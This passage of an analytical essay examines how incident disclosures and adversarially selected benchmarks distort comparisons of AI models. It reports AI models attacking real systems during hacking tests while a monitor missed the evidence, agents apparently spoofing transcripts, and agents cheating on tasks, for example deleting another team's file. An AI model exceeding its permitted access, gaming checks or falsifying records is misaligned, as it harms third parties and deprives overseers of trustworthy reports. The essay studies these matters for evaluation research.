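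The incidents were the same, but Anthropic had since run new experiments. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs the model had received during its incident, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

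In its July report, Anthropic also took some comfort from the research model, the newest of the three, which had stopped its attack after recognising that the target was real. Anthropic considered this consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned against concluding much from three cases. When researchers later replayed the transcript from that point, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time, so its good behaviour in July may have been luck.

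Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly sealed. The incidents required both the open connection and the models' behaviour, so evidence against either Irregular or Claude does not clear the other.

METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff, for an initial eight weeks with the option to extend. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published its findings. A separate METR review from October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the company's August risk report.

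METR published an investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in August. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts METR examined were "spoofed". If agents can falsify transcripts, reviews of past transcripts may miss incidents. Anthropic says Claude never tried to conceal evidence in its four cases.

### Whether disclosure makes a company look worse

A simple count of public incidents makes a company look worse for searching and disclosing. For about seven weeks after Irregular notified its clients, Google's public total stayed at zero while Anthropic's rose from three to four. Anthropic's fourth incident became public only because the company kept looking and reported what it found. Anthropic also published the 82% for Mythos 5, a striking figure that critics could quote, while Google's announcement included no equivalent for its Gemini models.

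But a company also takes a risk by staying silent, especially when another organisation knows about the incidents. Google confirmed its incidents after other developers had disclosed theirs, and Sabin pointed out that it had been one of the only AI labs that hadn't. A company that publishes early can also give its own explanation first. In its July report, Anthropic emphasised how its incidents differed from OpenAI's and gave a more favourable diagnosis than the one it later reached. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators even wondered whether the disclosures were a stunt to show off the models' power.

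A company may delay disclosure without trying to hide anything, because it needs time to warn the victims and find out what happened. Google says it contacted the affected organisations and worked with its testing partner on changes. Anthropic published six days after finding its first three incidents. It later said that its wish to disclose quickly had limited its early analysis, which it then had to revise.

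Irregular also made an incomplete list of affected companies look complete by protecting its clients' confidentiality, which a testing firm has good reason to do. Martin reports that on 7 August the firm refused to say whether the flaw had affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In its own account that month, Irregular said it had waited for public comments from all relevant customers, but Google did not confirm its incidents until September.

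Irregular could have avoided this without naming anyone by publishing one table that gave each client a letter and listed its runs with open internet access, runs searched and incidents found. Google's three incidents would then have been counted from the beginning.

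## Test sets built from one model's mistakes

Giving every model the same tasks removes the unequal searching that distorted the count of break-ins. But the choice of tasks can introduce selection again, as when Anthropic modelled its hacking exercise on incidents involving Mythos 5.

Designers of test sets often choose tasks this way on purpose because older tests have become too easy. By early 2025, leading models scored over 90% on popular tests, according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). Designers therefore try new questions on a panel of existing models and keep the ones the panel gets wrong. This adversarial selection makes a test harder, but using the same questions to compare a panel model with other models is unfair to the panel model.

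### Two equally good models

Suppose models A and B each answer 1,000 questions, and each gets a random 10% wrong, independently of the other. A designer keeps only the 100 questions that A got wrong. A scores 0% on them. B gets about 10 of them wrong, as it would with any other 100 questions, and scores about 90%. Nobody searched A's answers harder or graded them more strictly. If the designer had kept B's mistakes instead, B would have scored 0% and A about 90%.

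Real models tend to find the same questions hard, which narrows the gap. If B missed 40 of the 100 questions that A missed, it would score 60%. If it missed all 100, it would score 0%, the same as A.

The gap also narrows if A's answers vary between tries. Suppose A always fails 50 of the 1,000 questions, and its other 50 mistakes were random slips on the remaining 950. When A answers the 100 selected questions again, it fails the same 50 but gets about 47 of the others right, so it scores about 47%. If all 100 mistakes had been random slips, A would score about 90%, the same as B.

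Selecting against several models can also help, depending on the selection rule. In this table, each model independently fails 10% of the original 1,000 questions, and B is not on the panel.

| A question stays in the test if | Questions kept | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails it | 100 | 0% | 90% |
| A or a second panel model fails it | 190 | 47% | 90% |
| At least one of five panel models, including A, fails it | 410 | 76% | 90% |
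| At least two of the five fail it | 81 | 58% | 90% |

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) used a rule like the one in the last row, accepting a question only if at most three of five chosen models answered it correctly.

When one panel member is much weaker than the others, the selection lowers that model's score the most. If A shares the panel with a model that fails 40% of the questions, and one failure is enough to keep a question, 460 questions remain. The weaker model failed most of them, and A scores 78%.

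### Experiments with 18 models

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured these effects with 18 language models and four existing test sets. In two of the sets, models judge whether one sentence follows from another. The other two consist of multiple-choice questions that require common sense.

Phang and colleagues filtered the test sets with a procedure called AFLite. It takes one model's internal representation of each question, trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the training data, and deletes the test questions that enough of the classifiers answer correctly. It repeats this until few easy questions are left. They filtered with each of the 18 models in turn, then tested separately trained versions of all 18 on the remaining questions.

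Filtering with stronger models generally made the tests harder for all the models. On MNLI, one of the sentence tests, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

The models' ranking also changed with the filter. Some of this was noise, because the strongest filters compressed all scores on the sentence tests to between about 35% and 45%, where a few answers can change a model's rank. But noise would move models up as well as down, and when Phang and colleagues tested a model on questions filtered with that same model, its rank never rose. All but the weakest models fell several places.

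They saw signs of the same penalty in tests that people had written to fool a particular model. RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below chance on the two rounds of the ANLI test that targeted it, while most other models scored near chance. This evidence is thinner because it covers only two target models. The largest model in any of the experiments had 1.5 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, so the penalty may be larger or smaller today.

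### Questions with wrong official answers

Adversarial selection also collects faulty questions. If the official answer to a question is wrong, a model that answers correctly will seem to fail, and the designer will keep the question.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong official answer, and a model is marked wrong on all 20 and on 10% of the other 980. If the designer keeps only the questions marked wrong, 118 remain, and the share of faulty ones rises from 2% to 17%. If the designer keeps only questions that two such models both get marked wrong on, and their errors on the sound questions are independent, about 30 remain, and two-thirds of them are faulty. A stricter rule may therefore make a test look harder mainly by raising the share of faulty questions.

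In the sentence tests, where five people had labelled each question, Phang and colleagues found that the stronger the filtering model, the less those people agreed about the questions that remained. The researchers could not tell whether these questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

*Humanity's Last Exam* consists of 3,000 hard academic questions that its creators had tested on leading models. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 of its physics questions, 16 of which had an incorrect or physically impossible official answer. Selection may not be the only reason for these errors, since questions this hard are also difficult to check.

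### Humanity's First Exam

Between May and July 2026, Google researchers used adversarial selection to build a test of how reliably current models can answer questions that people find easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 544 of these questions for *Humanity's First Exam*, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

They wrote new questions and tried each one four times on each of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite. They kept a question only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. For each question, they then wrote four variants, for example by renaming things or changing details of the picture. The variants also had to produce at least one failure, this time from a panel that added Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8.

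This left 315 groups of five questions. The researchers dropped 64 groups because fewer than three of four people had solved the original question. They checked the remaining 251 and dropped another 115 for ambiguous wording, wrong official answers, grading problems or variants that had changed the task. Losing almost half of the groups at this stage suggests that the filter had collected many faulty questions, though some of the faults may have been there before. Finally, they removed one variant from each group, leaving 136 groups of four.

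The filter was lenient. If each of the five models had a 95% chance of answering a question correctly, the chance of at least one error in 20 answers would still be 64%. The chance would be 76% for variants, which used seven models and 28 answers. The test therefore probably contains many questions that the panel usually got right.

Kelly and colleagues avoided the most obvious unfairness by leaving the panel out of their main ranking of 18 models. Sixteen of those came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, and the other two in the last week. An appendix gives scores for five of the seven panel models alongside other older models:

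| Developer | Panel models | Older models not on the panel |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 84.5% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 87.2%; GPT-5.6 Terra: 81.6%; GPT-5.6 Luna: 75.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 83.6%; Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: 64.7% | Gemini 3 Flash: 77.3% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8: 71.3%; Claude Sonnet 4.6: 60.0% | Claude Opus 5: 81.3%; Claude Sonnet 5: 66.6% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than most older models outside the panel, so selection did not push them to the bottom. The two Claude models on the panel did worse than their successors, but that would be likely even without selection. The scores cover only questions that passed the filter, so they cannot show how much selection lowered each panel model's score.

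The newer models may have inherited some of the disadvantage. Three of the seven panel models came from Google, three from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. If new models repeat the mistakes of their developer's older ones, the questions would favour OpenAI, whose models took five of the top eight places in the main ranking. OpenAI's models may also have ranked high because they are better at these tasks. Kelly and colleagues could check by ranking the models again on only the questions that GPT-5.5 failed during selection.

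The researchers acknowledge choosing questions that expose models' blind spots. They defend this by noting that most of the ranked models are newer than the questions and do about equally well on the original questions and the variants. But the variants had to pass the same kind of filter, so this comparison cannot show that the filter did no harm. It is more reassuring that models from different companies often fail the same questions, because the more their mistakes overlap, the less it matters whose mistakes the designers started from. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

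The headline measure magnifies any remaining disadvantage, because it requires a model to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single answers but by 29.4 points on this measure.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the panel models, also graded the responses by comparing each one with the official answer. Claude Fable 5.2 audited the answers marked wrong and flagged only 3% of them as possibly correct. The audit did not cover answers marked correct, so it could not reveal wrong answers that Gemini had accepted.

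### Gray Swan's cheating test

The security company Gray Swan took a different approach in its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. One of the tracker's tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using.

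Gray Swan tested 20 models on the same 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Unequal searching is very unlikely to explain a range this wide. Every model faced the same scenarios, so detection could differ only in how graders judged the runs. If Astra had cheated as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash, the graders would have had to miss almost 99% of its cheating.

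That is unlikely, but it depends on who the graders were. An AI grader that reads the agents' reasoning might miss a lot, as Anthropic's monitor did with Mythos 5. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable at detecting cheating, so it builds loopholes into the tasks that let software tell when an agent has used one. The American standards institute NIST had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its review tool found, but cautions that the tool may have missed some.

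The number of runs also limits how precise these rates are. According to Faisal, Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, which means at least 125 runs per model. But repeated runs of one scenario are not independent evidence. A model that cheated in only one run would score 0.8%, so Astra's exact rate is uncertain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon may be partly luck.

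The gap between the extremes is much more secure. Variation between scenarios would add the most uncertainty if Gemini 3.8 Flash always cheated in some scenarios and never in the others. Even then, the 95% range for its rate would be roughly 44% to 82%, assuming the 25 scenarios were a random sample of possible ones.

However, adversarial selection alone can produce a large gap, as in the two-model example, where the failure rates were 100% and 10%. Gray Swan says its own researchers write the benchmarks and keep the items private. Judging the ranking also requires knowing whether they tried draft scenarios on particular models and kept the scenarios that provoked cheating. If they had built the test from Gemini 3.8 Flash's failures alone, Grok 4.7, from another developer, should have done much better, unless the two models cheat in the same situations. Selection against several of the worst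 models could still have widened the gap.

Gray Swan funds its own public tests, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. That is another reason for it to publish how it chose the scenarios.

The rates also apply only to these scenarios. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models examined in the institute's hacking tasks tried to cheat, and that GPT-5.4 did so 14.1% of the time. GPT-5.4 is an older model and was tested on different tasks, so the gap between its rate and Astra's 0.8% does not measure how much OpenAI's models have improved.

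### Choosing questions without favouring a model

Selection can mislead even when a developer compares only its own models. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on tests somebody built. If the developer had built those tests from the predecessor's failures, an equally safe successor would still look safer.

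The simplest fix is to select questions with one set of models and use a different set for the comparison. Phang and colleagues likewise recommend against using the filtering models to measure a test's difficulty. The models used for selection should preferably include some from every developer in the comparison, so that inherited mistakes do not count mainly against one company.

If the comparison has to include a panel model, the designers should at least discard the answers they used for selection and ask the model the same questions again. This removes the effect of random slips, but not of mistakes the model makes every time. In the earlier example, a second try raised A's score from 0% to 47%, still far below B's 90%. To remove the rest of the penalty, the designers need new, unfiltered questions. Kelly and colleagues could write new variants of their questions and keep every sound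 one, whether or not any model failed it.

Designers can also put every model in the comparison on the panel, with the same number of tries. Suppose A fails 100 of 1,000 questions and B fails 200, independently, and the designers keep the 280 that at least one of them failed. A then scores 64% and B 29%, which exaggerates the difference, but B still has exactly twice as many failures as A. If the designers also publish the size of the original pool, anyone can recover the true failure rates of 10% and 20%. A model that comes out later would have to answer all 1,000 questions, because on the selected 280 it would have the same advantage as any other model that was not on the panel.

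Designers should therefore publish the rule for choosing which questions to include, the panel models, the number of tries and the number of questions they discarded. They can keep the questions themselves private, as Gray Swan does, so that developers can't train on them.
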